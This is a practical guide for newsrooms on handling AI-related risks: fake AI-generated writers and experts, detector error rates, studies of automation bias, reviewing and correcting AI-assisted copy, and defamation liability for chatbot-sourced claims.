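*Canadian websites take down articles written by suspected fake, AI-generated persona* (Kestler-D'Amours, 2026) reports that other sites also removed the writer's articles, having judged that AI had probably generated the persona. The writer worked by email and rarely phoned, according to Türkiye Today's *Fake AI columnist dupes Canadian press to target Moroccan dissidents* (2026). That article also alleges a political purpose, which is harder to establish than the lack of a verifiable person.

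A byline at a respected publication shows only that the publication accepted an article. To use it as a reference, an editor has to write to the person who commissioned the article and ask whether they have met or spoken to the writer, and how they know the name is right. If that person relied on the writer's earlier work for someone else, the editor has to put the same questions to the earlier publication. In the Robson case, any editor in the chain could have ended it by insisting on a video call or a meeting.

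OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, has reported an Iranian operation of this sort called "Bogus Bylines", which involved almost 100 articles under seven bylines. That is about fourteen articles per byline, as many as plenty of honest freelancers have published. State-backed operators can afford to write for nothing, so the lack of a suspicious invoice is little evidence that a contributor is genuine. They find it harder to produce seven people who can each discuss their own reporting, and harder still to produce the people they interviewed.

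The outlet is sometimes as unreliable as the writer, and even an established publication can carry author pages for people who don't exist. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *The Rise of AI-Generated ‘News’ and Fake Journalists* (2026) summarises an investigation by the news site Futurism into a company that had bought dozens of legitimate publications. The company ran thousands of articles under more than 50 author personas, and later admitted that the bylines "did not identify real people". *Byline or bot?* (2026), from The Canadian Press, describes how the agency's reporters tried in October 2026 to contact "Geneviève Tremblay", the Quebec correspondent of We News, who had been covering several stories a day. They got error messages when they tried to reach her and all her colleagues.

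### Experts who answer too quickly

Reporters in a hurry often use a request service, a website where they post a question and companies or their public relations agencies offer somebody to answer it. A quotation in a news story can bring the company a link from a reputable site, which helps it rank higher in Google's results. Tobitt describes how Press Gazette traced a run of fake and dubious experts in 2025 to sellers of vapes, sex toys, CBD oil and essays, among others. Publishers removed or amended dozens of stories.

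Waugh (2026) reported in *Journalist response platform plays 'whack-a-mole' against AI deluge of PR content* that Qwoted, an American request service, has since banned hundreds of agencies, executives and experts. One was James Allen of Billpin, a finance expert whom outlets including CBS News, the *New York Post* and Business Insider had featured dozens of times in total. Qwoted banned his profile for repeatedly submitting AI-generated material and failing its verification process. His LinkedIn profile has disappeared, the company's website is blank, and he has not answered Press Gazette's requests to show that he exists.

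Dan Simon, Qwoted's chief executive, has seen real agencies offer invented experts and also real people who claim expertise they lack. A video call exposes an invented expert, but a real person with false credentials can pass one. To verify credentials, a reporter needs to check a university's staff page, a professional register or the body that awarded the qualification. In Allen's case, an American association of financial educators had questioned the credentials he claimed. Qwoted membership did not guarantee that a member's expertise was real during the years when Allen had an account there, and the bans came after he had been quoted.

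These checks may feel like a lot of work for a one-sentence comment in a routine money story, and it is usually easier to ring somebody the desk already knows. If the comment isn't worth a phone call, the story can run without it.

### Pages that arrive ready-made

Newspapers also buy finished columns, puzzles and supplements from syndicators, which sell the same material to many titles. Buyers tend to assume that the syndicator has edited it. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* and the *Philadelphia Inquirer* carried a supplement with a summer reading list that included books that do not exist. King Features, a syndicator owned by Hearst, had supplied the supplement, which a real freelancer, Marco Buscaglia, had produced partly with AI.

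An identity check would not have helped, because Buscaglia was who he claimed to be. King Features had a strict policy against AI content, but he did not disclose that he had used it. The *Sun-Times* printed the section without having its own editors review it or telling readers that it came from outside the newspaper. Anyone with the list could have checked every title on a bookseller's website in 15 minutes.

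The paper now requires licensed editorial material to meet its own standards and to carry a clear notice of where it came from. That makes the seller's promises enforceable, but someone still has to look for errors such as false book titles. Few newspapers can re-report everything they buy, but they can check a few items in each supplement, such as a title, a phone number and a quotation, and send the whole supplement back if one is wrong.

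Sports Illustrated had a similar problem in 2023 with product reviews from the company AdVon Commerce. AdVon assured the magazine's publisher that people had written all the reviews and that it used software to detect AI text. But AdVon had let writers use invented names, and one reviewer's portrait was for sale on a website for AI-generated headshots.

### Pictures

A reverse image search takes a picture and returns pages that carry the same or a similar one. It could have found the Sports Illustrated reviewer's face, because its seller displayed it online. It is also the quickest way to expose an old photograph presented as showing a new event. For example, if a picture of "last night's flood" appeared on a travel blog in 2019, it was not taken last night.

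An empty search result is much weaker evidence, because neither a newly generated face nor a genuine new photograph has earlier copies to find. The writer who deceived the Mississippi Free Press had sent an AI-generated headshot, and an editor who searched for it and found nothing might have been reassured.

An editor can use a reverse image search to find the person who first put a news picture online. The editor sorts the copies by date, follows the credits back and contacts that person, ideally by phone, to ask where they stood, what happened just before and whether they have other frames. Most people who photograph a fire take several pictures, and faking a consistent set is harder than faking one convincing image. The editor should also ask for the original file, which may record the time and the device. Social networks commonly strip that information from uploaded photographs. The picture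 desk can then compare buildings and road signs with street-level maps, and the light with the time of day.

An altered photograph is harder to check than an invented one because most of it is true. In the altered photograph of Thai police, for example, the officers, uniforms and setting can all match other sources while one part of the frame is false. A reverse search may not settle the matter either if every copy online comes from the altered version. Journalists can check the picture by getting the original file from whoever took it and comparing the two. Pictures from official bodies need the same check, because a police press office can use editing tools too. If the desk can't reach the photographer, it can leave the picture out, since a news story rarely depends on a particular image.

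### What AI-text detectors can and cannot tell an editor

Early AI-text detectors mostly measured predictability, flagging text if a language model could easily predict each next word. Newer ones, such as Pangram, are classifiers trained to distinguish human from AI writing using large numbers of both, often on matching subjects. They give each text a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which a text is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more AI text but also flags more human writing by mistake.

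Edwards, at the Mississippi Free Press, dismissed AI detectors as not very reliable, which was a fair description of the early ones. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven of them on 91 human-written essays from an English test for foreign students. On average, the detectors flagged about 61% of the essays as AI. People writing in a second language tend to use more common words, which makes their prose easier to predict.

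The best current detectors are far better. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, University of Chicago economists Jabarian and Imas (2025) compared several and found that Pangram's rates of flagging human text and missing AI text were both close to zero on all but the shortest passages. The Maryland team's false-alarm rate was also low, at 0.1%. The share of AI text missed varies more, from about 3% to nearly a third in the tests already described. Neither figure is an exact rate for pitches, where a writer may have edited the AI text or used another tool to disguise it.

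Even a detector with a low error rate can wrongly flag many honest writers when most submissions are human-written. Suppose an editor receives 1,000 submissions and AI wrote 50 of them. A detector that finds 90% of the AI texts flags 45 and misses 5. If it also flags 2% of the 950 honest submissions, that adds 19 false flags. If the editor rejected all 64 flagged submissions, about 30% of the rejections would go to honest writers.

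At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector catches as many AI texts as before, but the wrong flags rise to about 48, so a flag is slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

| AI-written, out of 1,000 | Honest texts wrongly flagged | Right flags | Wrong flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 45 | 19 | 70% |
| 50 | 5% | 45 | 48 | 48% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 45 | 1 | 98% |
| 500 | 2% | 450 | 10 | 98% |

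The last row matters because the share of AI-written pitches has probably grown. City AM's *Mass hallucinations* quotes a desk head at a British tabloid describing "a blizzard" of them. When half the submissions come from AI, nearly every flag is right even at a 2% false-positive rate, but the detector also misses 50 AI-written pitches. So the same detector, with the same error rates, should be used differently at a newspaper's open pitch address than in the inbox of an editor who deals with thirty regular writers.

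A detector can also make more mistakes with some groups of writers than its average error rate suggests. Suppose 100 of the 950 honest submissions come from people writing in a second language, and the detector wrongly flags 10% of those and about 1% of the rest. The overall rate is still 2%, with 19 false alarms, but 10 of them affect second-language writers, who make up only about a tenth of the honest writers. An editor can ask the developer for error rates on second-language writing, or run the detector on work that known contributors wrote before chatbots existed.

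Detectors could have helped at *Science*. After the fraud came out, Pangram's analysis of the pitch and the first draft indicated heavy use of AI, and a flag in the spring might have prompted a phone call. But a flag can't show who sent the text. A genuine writer may have used AI for part of the work, which is a matter for the newsroom's guideline, and an impostor who writes the copy without AI will pass. When a text is flagged, it makes sense to ask for notes and recordings and call somebody quoted in the piece. The same checks are useful for an unknown writer whom the detector has cleared.

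### The cost to honest newcomers

Brendan Maher, the *Nature* features editor who helped to alert Williams, told the *Columbia Journalism Review* that he hates how the fraud hurts junior people, because he now has to mistrust anyone new. Edwards regretted the same thing in Mississippi. Editors can keep out fake authors at no expense by commissioning only writers they know, but this also shuts out beginners, people without contacts in the trade and reporters in countries where a foreign newspaper has no staff, and that harm never appears in a corrections column.

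The *Ottawa Citizen*, a daily newspaper in Canada's capital, has a rule of meeting contributors in person. The rule would have stopped Robson, and it would also stop an operation abroad that uses seven invented names. For a city paper whose contributors mostly live nearby, a meeting takes an hour and costs little, and the conversation may help the contributor write better.

The same rule at an international magazine would exclude most of the people it needs. A reporter in Lagos can't drop in on an editor in London, and in practice neither can a carer or a disabled writer two hundred miles away. Applied strictly, the rule would even stop the *Citizen* from using a writer in the Arctic territories with a story relevant to Ottawa. Meeting in person is more secure than a video call, but probably not by much. Discussing the reporting in detail on a call, and contacting two interviewees through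 independently found numbers, would have exposed nearly every invented writer described here.

A paper can normally meet contributors in person and offer a similarly strong check to those who can't travel, such as a video call plus a reference from an editor who has met them. A local journalists' union or a partner newsroom could also meet them on the paper's behalf. A kill fee, which is part-payment for a commissioned piece the paper doesn't use, would keep the writer from bearing the cost of a slow check.

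The checks should also apply to everyone who is new to the editor, whatever their name, accent or reputation. Extra suspicion of beginners and foreigners would not have protected *Science*, whose impostor chose the name of an established British journalist because editors would trust it.

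## Reviewing copy before publication and correcting it afterwards

Human review is most newsrooms' main protection against AI errors, and it begins after a reporter has checked the claims in a story. Reviewers still miss many errors, so a newsroom that publishes AI-assisted copy every day also needs a routine for corrections.

### What a reviewer has to do

A reviewer needs the draft, the source record, time to open the sources, and the authority to hold the story. Someone who has only the draft can judge whether it makes sense, but AI drafts nearly always make sense, even when they contain errors.

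*Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, includes a test of how much looking up source figures helps a reviewer catch errors. An AI model reviewed drafts with planted errors in a company's financial figures and could look up a limited number of lines in the company's real statement. It caught none of the errors with no look-ups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The test used only 25 faulty drafts for each number of look-ups and no human reviewers, but a person without the statement would have much the same difficulty.

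The reviewer also has to read the final version. In July 2026 the British news site Bristol Live ended a Facebook post with what looked like a chatbot's offer to write alternative headlines. Two months earlier the Telegraph had published a paragraph, in the middle of a story about Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, that appeared to be a chatbot introducing two suggested subheadings. Tobitt lists both cases. Anyone who read those lines would have seen that they weren't news, so either someone added them after the final review or nobody reviewed the copy. A newsroom can catch such late additions by sending copy back to the reviewer whenever someone uses AI to change it after approval.

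Anyone named as a story's reviewer should have seen the copy. Kaitlin Durbin, a government reporter in Cleveland, found her byline on a story she had neither written nor reviewed, which Cleveland.com had published while she was on her honeymoon. The site removed her name, added a note and credited its Express Desk, which uses AI tools to help produce stories.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Even reviewers who know a story well can miss a mistake in an AI version of it. McClatchy, an American newspaper chain, uses a program called the Content Scaling Agent to rewrite its reporters' stories for different audiences, and the reporters review the results. McClatchy tells them that the tool does not add, change or invent facts. In April 2026 the Sacramento Bee published one of these versions, about sexual assault allegations against a member of Congress. According to CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026),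 one sentence mixed up the experiences of different women, and the reporters behind the original story had read the new version and missed the mistake. A tool can make this kind of error by attaching a true detail to the wrong person. A reporter who remembers the interviews will recognise every detail, which may make the swap harder to notice.

People also tend to defer to machines. Psychologists call this automation bias, and researchers first described it in aviation. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) measured how much people defer to a chatbot, using seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind quickly and the right one takes some thought. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it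 costs five.

In the main laboratory study, 121 people answered questions alone and 238 could consult a chatbot on each question. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions and a tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short, confident explanation. Those with access consulted it on just over half the questions, and when they did, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time.

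People working alone answered 46% of the questions correctly. People using the chatbot answered 71% correctly when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was wrong. Their average confidence was 77 out of 100, against 65 for people working alone, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

The 80% figure overstates the harm because the wrong answers were tempting, and some participants would have given them without the bad advice. The drop from 46% to 31.5% is a fairer measure of the advice's effect.

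Shaw and Nave then tested time pressure on 485 people, giving some of them 30 seconds a question. Without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 47% to 33%. Under the limit, participants who used the chatbot at least twice got 71% of answers right when it was right and 12% when it was wrong. These results help to explain why journalists on deadline use chatbots.

In their last study, with 450 people, the researchers tried to make some participants more careful by giving them 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and telling them immediately whether they were right. These participants rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group, but still accepted more than half. Because the researchers combined money with feedback, they can't tell which helped.

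Across all the experiments, when participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they gave its answer 73% of the time. In 20% of cases they overruled it and answered correctly, and in the rest they overruled it but were still wrong. Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of AI answers "cognitive surrender".

Editors differ from these participants because finding errors is their job and they can open the sources. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw called the experiments a clean demonstration but not a complete map of how people use AI in ordinary life.

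Professional experience only partly protects reviewers from accepting an AI system's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI system but that the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% when the suggestion was right to 20% when it was wrong. Among very experienced ones, it fell from 82% to 46%. Few newsrooms would keep a tool that was wrong so often, but a summariser that has worked well all week gives editors a similar opening run of correct answers.

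The closest study of journalists is *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (Wang, Lua and colleagues, 2025). Five student journalists spent 14 weeks turning news articles into short TikTok videos with a tool that drafted the scripts, and an editor judged each video. The editor traced 11 of the 15 major problems and 15 of the 19 minor ones to the AI. The students had spoken the lines on camera, so they can't have skimmed past the problems. When the researchers asked why they had kept phrases such as "a little bird told me", the typical answer was "I guess it seemed OK". Two professional television journalists in a shorter study also accepted flawed suggestions.

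Most of these problems concerned tone and clarity, such as a script that sounded like an advertisement. The students who used the tool missed them, and an editor who had not used it caught them. The counts don't show that the AI was worse than a person, because the students used the tool for 20 of their 26 videos and most problems would have come from it anyway. One student's videos made without the tool contained too little information to publish. The students improved as they learned what the tool was likely to suggest, and two of them finished with videos that needed no changes.

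Evidence on reviewer fatigue comes from managers' accounts rather than experiments. Scroll's Sannuta Raghu told the Reuters Institute that reviewers have to check AI-assisted copy in minute detail when they would happily have published the same words from a colleague. Annika Ruoranen, who used to lead responsible AI at the Finnish broadcaster Yle, worries that the extra work falls to middle managers whose days are already full.

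### How many errors get through

Suppose an AI-assisted item contains 20 checkable claims, and each has an independent 2% chance of being wrong. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.98^20, or about 67%, so about 33% of such items would contain at least one error.

If review catches 80% of the errors, each claim has a 0.4% chance of being wrong when the item is published. The chance that all 20 claims are right is now 0.996 to the power of 20, or about 92%, so about 8% of items still contain an error.

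| Errors that review catches | Items published with an error | At 10 items a day | At 100 items a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 3.3 | 33 |
| 30% | 25% | 2.5 | 25 |
| 80% | 8% | 0.8 | 8 |
| 95% | 2% | 0.2 | 2 |

A catch rate of 80% may be too high. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, which is close to the 30% row.

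More output also leaves reviewers less time for each item. Say a reviewer works eight hours and needs three minutes to check one claim against its source, the time *Counting the Bandages* gives for a look-up. With 10 items a day, the reviewer has 48 minutes for each, enough to check 16 of its 20 claims. If the reviewer picks claims at random and spots every error in the ones checked, review catches 80% of errors, and fewer than one faulty item a day is published.

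If AI drafting raises output to 40 items a day with the same reviewer, each item gets 12 minutes, enough to check four claims, and review catches 20% of errors. About 28% of items, or 11 a day, are then published with an error. Output has risen fourfold and the number of faulty items about fourteenfold.

Real reviewers do better than this calculation implies because they check the riskiest claims first. Errors also tend to cluster, so fewer items contain errors than the calculation suggests, but those items contain more of them. For example, Berlingske's summariser fabricated several quotations at once when it ran without its source article.

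Published work is consistent with the more pessimistic rows of the table. In November 2022 the technology site CNET began testing an in-house AI tool that drafted short explainers on financial services. Editors wrote the outlines and edited the drafts before publication. After critics found factual errors in one story, the team audited all 77 and corrected 41 (53%). The editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo, said that only a small number needed substantial correction. Others had transposed numbers, incomplete company names or vague wording, so 53% is not the share of stories with a false statement. The tool is also long out of date, but these errors remained after editors had reviewed every draft.

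More recently, Russell and colleagues found errors in 41% of AI-generated articles. If those articles had 20 claims each, about 2.6% of the claims were still wrong after whatever review took place, which is more than the 2% that the example assumes before review.

In a report by the television station KVIA, Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at the Reuters Institute, says that "the really egregious cases have been few and far between". This can be true even if the error rate is high, since most errors are minor. But a newsroom that publishes many items will still publish serious errors regularly. If one published error in a hundred is serious, a newsroom with 100 items a day and an 80% catch rate publishes a serious one about every twelve days. A newsroom with 10 items a day does so about three times a year.

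### Making review work better

Scroll limits its reviewers' workload, and other newsrooms can work out a similar limit. If each claim takes three minutes to check, a 20-claim item takes an hour, so a reviewer should get no more than eight such items in an eight-hour day, and fewer if they have other duties. Managers are most tempted to lift the limit on busy news days, when errors are also most likely.

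Not every item needs a full check. *Counting the Bandages* estimates that an error that gets through takes ten hours of work to deal with. On that estimate, an hour's check saves time overall if more than one item in ten contains an error. For a weather summary from a reliable tool, a quick look at the main figures may be enough. An error about a named person can take far more than ten hours to deal with, so these items need a full check even if the tool rarely fails.

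A checklist is useful if reviewers have to open a source to complete it. A reviewer can tick "facts checked" without checking anything, but has to open the court record to enter the page number where the charge appears. Checklists can also help reviewers catch omissions, which are hard to notice from the draft alone. The reviewer lists the qualifications in the source before reading the draft, then looks for each one. This would have exposed the missing "despite uncertainty" in Berlingske's quotation.

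Fox and colleagues found that a similar list helps AI reviewers, which are bad at noticing omissions. They gave AI models pairs of medical notes, one sound and one flawed, and measured how often the models scored the flawed note lower. Guessing would give 50%. The models did so in 79% to 94% of cases when the flaw was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing. Listing the facts first and checking them one at a time helped, but the better of two such methods still caught only 37% of the notes with omissions. A newsroom that uses AI as an extra reader can trust it more to catch an altered name or number than a dropped "allegedly". The physicians in the planted-error experiment caught omissions about as often as other errors, so a human reader adds most when checking for omissions.

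In the 20-claim example, a second human reader who caught 80% of the errors the first one missed would cut the share of faulty items from 8% to under 2%. The gain is smaller in practice, because both readers can miss the same error in a smooth sentence, and each may relax on the assumption that the other has checked. If the second reader caught only half of the remaining errors, about 4% of items would still be faulty. The second reader should therefore start from the sources, without seeing the first reader's ticks. Since this takes as long as the first review, it makes sense only for risky copy, such as accusations, health advice, election information and stories in which a tool could swap details between several people. The Sacramento Bee's story fell into two of these categories.

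Sampling means picking published items at random and checking every claim in them. It comes too late for people who have already read the items, but it measures how well review is working and shows reviewers what they missed. Shaw and Nave's last study gives some reason to expect that this feedback helps, although their participants got it within seconds and were paid for accuracy.

A small sample is enough to detect a high error rate. At CNET's rate, checking five stories would have turned up at least one that needed correcting 98% of the time. CNET learned of the problem from outsiders, after months of publishing. If only 8% of items are faulty, checking five will turn up a faulty one about a third of the time, and an editor needs to check about 30 for a 90% chance. Estimating the error rate takes a larger sample. If 41 of 100 sampled articles are faulty, the true rate could be anywhere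 from about 31% to 51%, so a monthly sample of that size would reveal a sharp drop in quality but not a modest improvement.

Some faults show only when many items are checked together. The BBC's James Fletcher gave the Reuters Institute the example of a translation tool that uses male pronouns more often than female ones. A reviewer reading one article has no reason to object to a doctor being called "he", because that doctor may be a man, but the imbalance is plain across 10,000 texts. Kasper Lindskow, head of AI at the Danish publisher JP/Politikens, expects checks across many texts to become more necessary as AI does more of the work. Such checks would not have found the mixed-up witnesses in Sacramento, but they suit repeated small faults, such as the wrong days of the week that CJR also found in the Bee's evening roundups.

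A small paper that can adopt only one of these measures should limit how much copy each reviewer handles. Checklists and second readers achieve little when reviewers have no time, and sampling only reveals the problem.

### Correcting an error after publication

When somebody reports an error, an editor should first save the published version and then stop the error from spreading. Besides the article page, the faulty text may also be in a newsletter waiting to go out, a phone alert, a social media post, an audio version or tomorrow's print edition. Tools like McClatchy's can carry an error from the original story into every version they make of it.

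The newsroom should keep the prompt, any files given to the tool, its output, the name of the model and each draft. A reporter can't count on recreating the output later, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time and the company may have replaced the model. Without these records, editors can't tell whether the tool invented something or the reporter misread it. Chat histories may contain confidential material, so only the people investigating an error should have access to them.

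A newsroom should directly contact the people a story has wronged. After the Journal of the Law Society of Scotland removed a "Victoria Goldiee" article in October 2025, its editor, Joshua King, wrote to the people quoted and apologised. The Dutch edition of Harper's Bazaar handled a complaint less well. The novelist Thomas Heerma van Voss noticed that its list of the best Dutch books of 2024 misdescribed the plots, including his own. The magazine corrected and republished the piece without answering his question about whether AI had written it. Its publisher did not admit that AI had written it until the broadcaster NOS asked.

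An editor who finds one error has reason to look for more. Peter Vandermeersch realised in late 2025 that two of his blog posts contained AI-generated quotations and left them uncorrected, months before NRC's investigation found many more. Editors tend to check the author's other work, as the *New York Times* did after a freelance reviewer's AI tool put phrases from a *Guardian* review into his draft. Checking other work made with the same tool is just as important, since a fault in the software affects everyone who uses it. CNET's audit covered every story its AI tool had drafted. At an hour each, 77 stories would take one editor about two working weeks, which is a lot for a small paper but manageable for a large one.

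The correction note should state the error, the correct information, how long the error was online and how it happened. For an invented case, it might read: "For five hours this morning, this article wrongly said that Jane Roe had been convicted of fraud. She faces a charge and has not stood trial. We took the error from an AI summary and did not check it against the court record. We apologise to Ms Roe."

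This wording mentions the tool but leaves the responsibility with the newspaper. The *New York Times* did the same when it wrote that its reporter should have checked the Poilievre quotation. Editors need to establish the cause of an error before they state it. At Politiken, the correction and the editor-in-chief gave different accounts of which tool had failed. Repeating a false accusation in a note also brings it to people who missed the original. If few readers saw the article, the note can say only that it misstated the outcome of Ms Roe's case. A lawyer should check the wording, since it can affect a legal claim.

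Editors can easily forget to correct copies of an article published elsewhere. Advance Publications often shares articles among its American titles, according to Russell and colleagues, so a correction on one site leaves the error on the others unless somebody passes it on. The *Chicago Sun-Times* could delete its summer reading list, which included nonexistent books, from its electronic edition but not from the printed papers, and King Features had to contact the other titles that had bought the list. A syndicator can send every buyer the corrected text and ask each to confirm the change. Searching the web for a distinctive sentence from the faulty version can find unrecorded copies.

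### Removing a story or leaving it up with a note

Business Insider had published two first-person essays by "Margaux Blanchard". When it learned the writer had misrepresented their identity, it widened its inquiry to similar essays and by September 2025 had removed 38 in total. Jamie Heller, the editor-in-chief, told staff that the additional essays were removed because of concerns about the authors' "identity or veracity", and that the inquiry had found no such problem in news articles or videos. The Washington Post reported that Business Insider had also replaced the pages of 19 authors with editor's notes.

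Removal was reasonable because a personal essay depends on one person's account. If editors can't establish that the person exists, they have no true version to publish instead. But because removal required only concern, not proof, a genuine writer who used a pen name for a painful story could also have lost the work.

A removed article should leave an explanation at the same address so that people who read it can learn that it was false. The Mississippi Free Press kept the page of its fake column and replaced the text with a note. The non-profit site Outrider did the same with a Goldiee article, but wrote only that the article had not met editorial standards, so readers couldn't tell whether the problem was a false quotation or a missing permission. King's note in Scotland was more useful because readers could learn from it that the quotations were probably fabricated.

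When a story is mostly sound, editors should correct it and add a note. The Sacramento Bee changed the sentence about the women's accounts without publishing a correction, which CJR described as an apparent breach of McClatchy's policy. But Greg Farmer, a McClatchy executive, said that journalists had confirmed the article was factual before publication, and that an editor had changed it because it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a particular statement.

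Even if Farmer's account is right, the Bee owed its readers a note, because some may have thought the wrong woman made the statement, and changing the text helped only later readers. An unannounced change can also keep the error out of the newsroom's own count of mistakes, which makes its review look more effective than it is.

A sensible rule is to add a note to an edit only if someone who read the earlier version might still believe something false or act on it. Fixing a misspelt adjective doesn't need a note, but correcting the day of a public meeting does, because a reader could turn up on the wrong day.

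## Defamation and false statements about real people

Defamation is publishing a false statement that damages the reputation of a real person or company. Lawyers call it libel in print, online or on air, and slander in conversation. AI tools add to the risk because they can attribute an arrest, a lawsuit or a sacking to the wrong person. Quickly correcting an error reduces the harm, but the person it was about can still sue.

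### What a claimant has to show

Suppose a local paper reports that "the treasurer of Oakdale Football Club took money from the charity box". The treasurer can sue the paper as the publisher of that sentence, even though it doesn't name him, because people in Oakdale know who he is. The sentence is defamatory because it would make reasonable people think worse of him, and it makes a factual claim that a court can test, whereas "the treasurer is hopeless" is only an opinion. He loses if he did take the money, and the two sides usually argue about truth, fault and harm, which countries treat differently.

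In the United States, the fault a claimant has to prove depends on who the claimant is. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court required public officials to prove "actual malice", and it later extended the rule to public figures such as celebrities. Actual malice means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true; it does not require spite. The claimant must prove it with clear and convincing evidence.

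Recklessness depends on what the journalist actually thought. Under *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the publisher must have had serious doubts about whether the story was true, so a failure to check is not enough by itself. But the court added that claims of good faith are unlikely to persuade when a story rests wholly on "an unverified anonymous telephone call". An unchecked chatbot answer looks much like that call, though it is unclear how far judges will accept the comparison.

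*Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) lets each state choose its own standard for defamation claims by private people, as long as it requires some fault. Most states chose negligence, which means the publisher took less care than a reasonable publisher would. Some people count as public figures only in stories about a controversy they have joined. If a story is about a matter of public concern, even a private person generally has to prove actual malice to win punitive damages.

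The same error can have different legal results depending on who is misquoted. A reporter who honestly mistakes an AI summary for a senator's own words has been careless but probably not reckless, so the senator would probably lose a defamation suit. A café owner misquoted in the same way could probably prove fault.

### England and Germany

| | United States | England and Wales | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
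| Truth | Claimant proves the statement false, at least on matters of public concern | Newspaper proves it substantially true | Newspaper usually has to prove a damaging factual claim |
| Fault | Negligence or actual malice | Not needed, but care matters to the public interest defence | Not needed for an order to stop; needed for damages |
| Harm | Claimant proves it, or the court presumes it in some cases | Serious harm to reputation | Serious interference, for payment beyond financial loss |

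A newspaper that can't trace its facts is harder to defend against a defamation claim in England. Under the Defamation Act 2013, the claimant has to show that the statement caused or is likely to cause serious harm, which for a company means serious financial loss. The newspaper then has to defend itself. It can prove that the statement is substantially true, or show that it reasonably believed publication was in the public interest. Judges consider what the journalists did to check the statement, so an editor who relied on a chatbot has little evidence for either defence.

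Newspapers with human sources also find these defences hard to sustain. The Telegraph argued that its sexual misconduct allegations against the entrepreneur Zia Chishti were true and in the public interest. It later withdrew both arguments, apologised in court in March 2025 and paid him a substantial sum, according to *Telegraph apologises to Zia Chishti*, published by 5RB, the barristers' chambers that acted for him.

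German law protects reputation as part of a wider right of personality, which companies also have in a more limited form. Someone can get a court order against a false statement without proving that the publisher was careless, and can claim damages if it was. A newspaper reporting a suspicion needs a minimum of evidence and normally has to ask the person for a response first, which an AI tool does not do.

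### Why the newspaper is the publisher

The law generally treats someone who repeats a defamatory statement as if they had made it, and a newspaper repeats a chatbot's statement by publishing it. Writing "according to ChatGPT, the treasurer stole the money" therefore protects the paper no more than quoting a neighbour's gossip would.

Several American states protect a newspaper from defamation claims when it reprints a story from a reputable news agency without reason to doubt it. This defence is unlikely to help a newspaper that repeats a chatbot's false statement, because a chatbot has no reporters or editors and its maker tells users to check its answers. Section 230, the American law that shields websites from liability for what other people post, doesn't cover a newspaper's own articles.

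The newspaper might try to recover its losses from the company that supplied the tool, but the injured person does not have to wait for that separate dispute to be resolved. Suppliers' standard terms tend to make the customer responsible for checking output and to limit what the supplier pays.

### An athlete and a namesake

*Defamation in the AI Age*, by the law firm Haynes Boone, poses the example of a newspaper reporter who is writing a feature about a college football player and asks an AI tool about his life off the field. The answer includes an arrest for suspected drink-driving in his first year. The person arrested was a different player with the same name, but the reporter doesn't check and the paper prints the claim.

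If the player, here called Jordan Ellis, loses a $40,000 sponsorship deal because of the story, he can sue the newspaper's owner, the reporter, any editor who approved the line, and another newspaper that reprinted the story. In practice he would sue the owner, which is liable for its employees and has the money to pay. He can also sue the maker of the AI tool, though with less chance of success. The other Jordan Ellis has no claim over the reported arrest, because he was the person arrested.

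He can easily prove most of his case. Thousands of people read the story, and his photograph and team identify him. A report of a drink-driving arrest is damaging, and police records can show that he wasn't arrested. The law protects fair and accurate reports of official records, but that doesn't help the newspaper, because no record links this Ellis to the arrest.

Fault is a harder question. His lawyers would argue that he is a private person and that negligence is enough, while the newspaper would argue that a star player is a public figure. A court might accept that he is a public figure in a story about his play but doubt it in a story about an arrest. Either way, the lawyers would ask for the story's source record.

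| What the source record shows | Negligence, if Ellis is a private person | Actual malice, if he is a public figure |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter matched the name, birth date and university to a police log, which was itself wrong | Probably not | No |
| Reporter read a genuine report of the arrest but did not compare the two men's ages | Probably | Probably not, because the mistake was honest |
| The tool's answer is the only source, and nobody is listed as having checked it | Almost certainly | Arguable, by comparison with the anonymous phone call |
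| An editor wrote "same Ellis?" and approved the story without an answer | Almost certainly | Quite likely, because the editor had doubts |

It's safer for the newspaper to keep a record, even though the last two rows would help Ellis. Without one, it can't prove the careful work in the first row, and in England it needs that evidence for its own defence. The chat history may survive on the supplier's computers anyway, and a court can penalise a company that destroys documents once it expects a claim. If a cell is blank, it's better to hold back the sentence about the arrest until somebody has filled it in.

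If Ellis proves negligence but not actual malice, he can recover the $40,000 and compensation for the harm to his reputation, but not punitive damages. In England, the newspaper could not prove the arrest or show that it had reasonably relied on the tool, so its lawyers would advise a quick apology and settlement. In Germany, Ellis could get a court order barring the newspaper from repeating the statement, even if the reporter had done everything in the first row.

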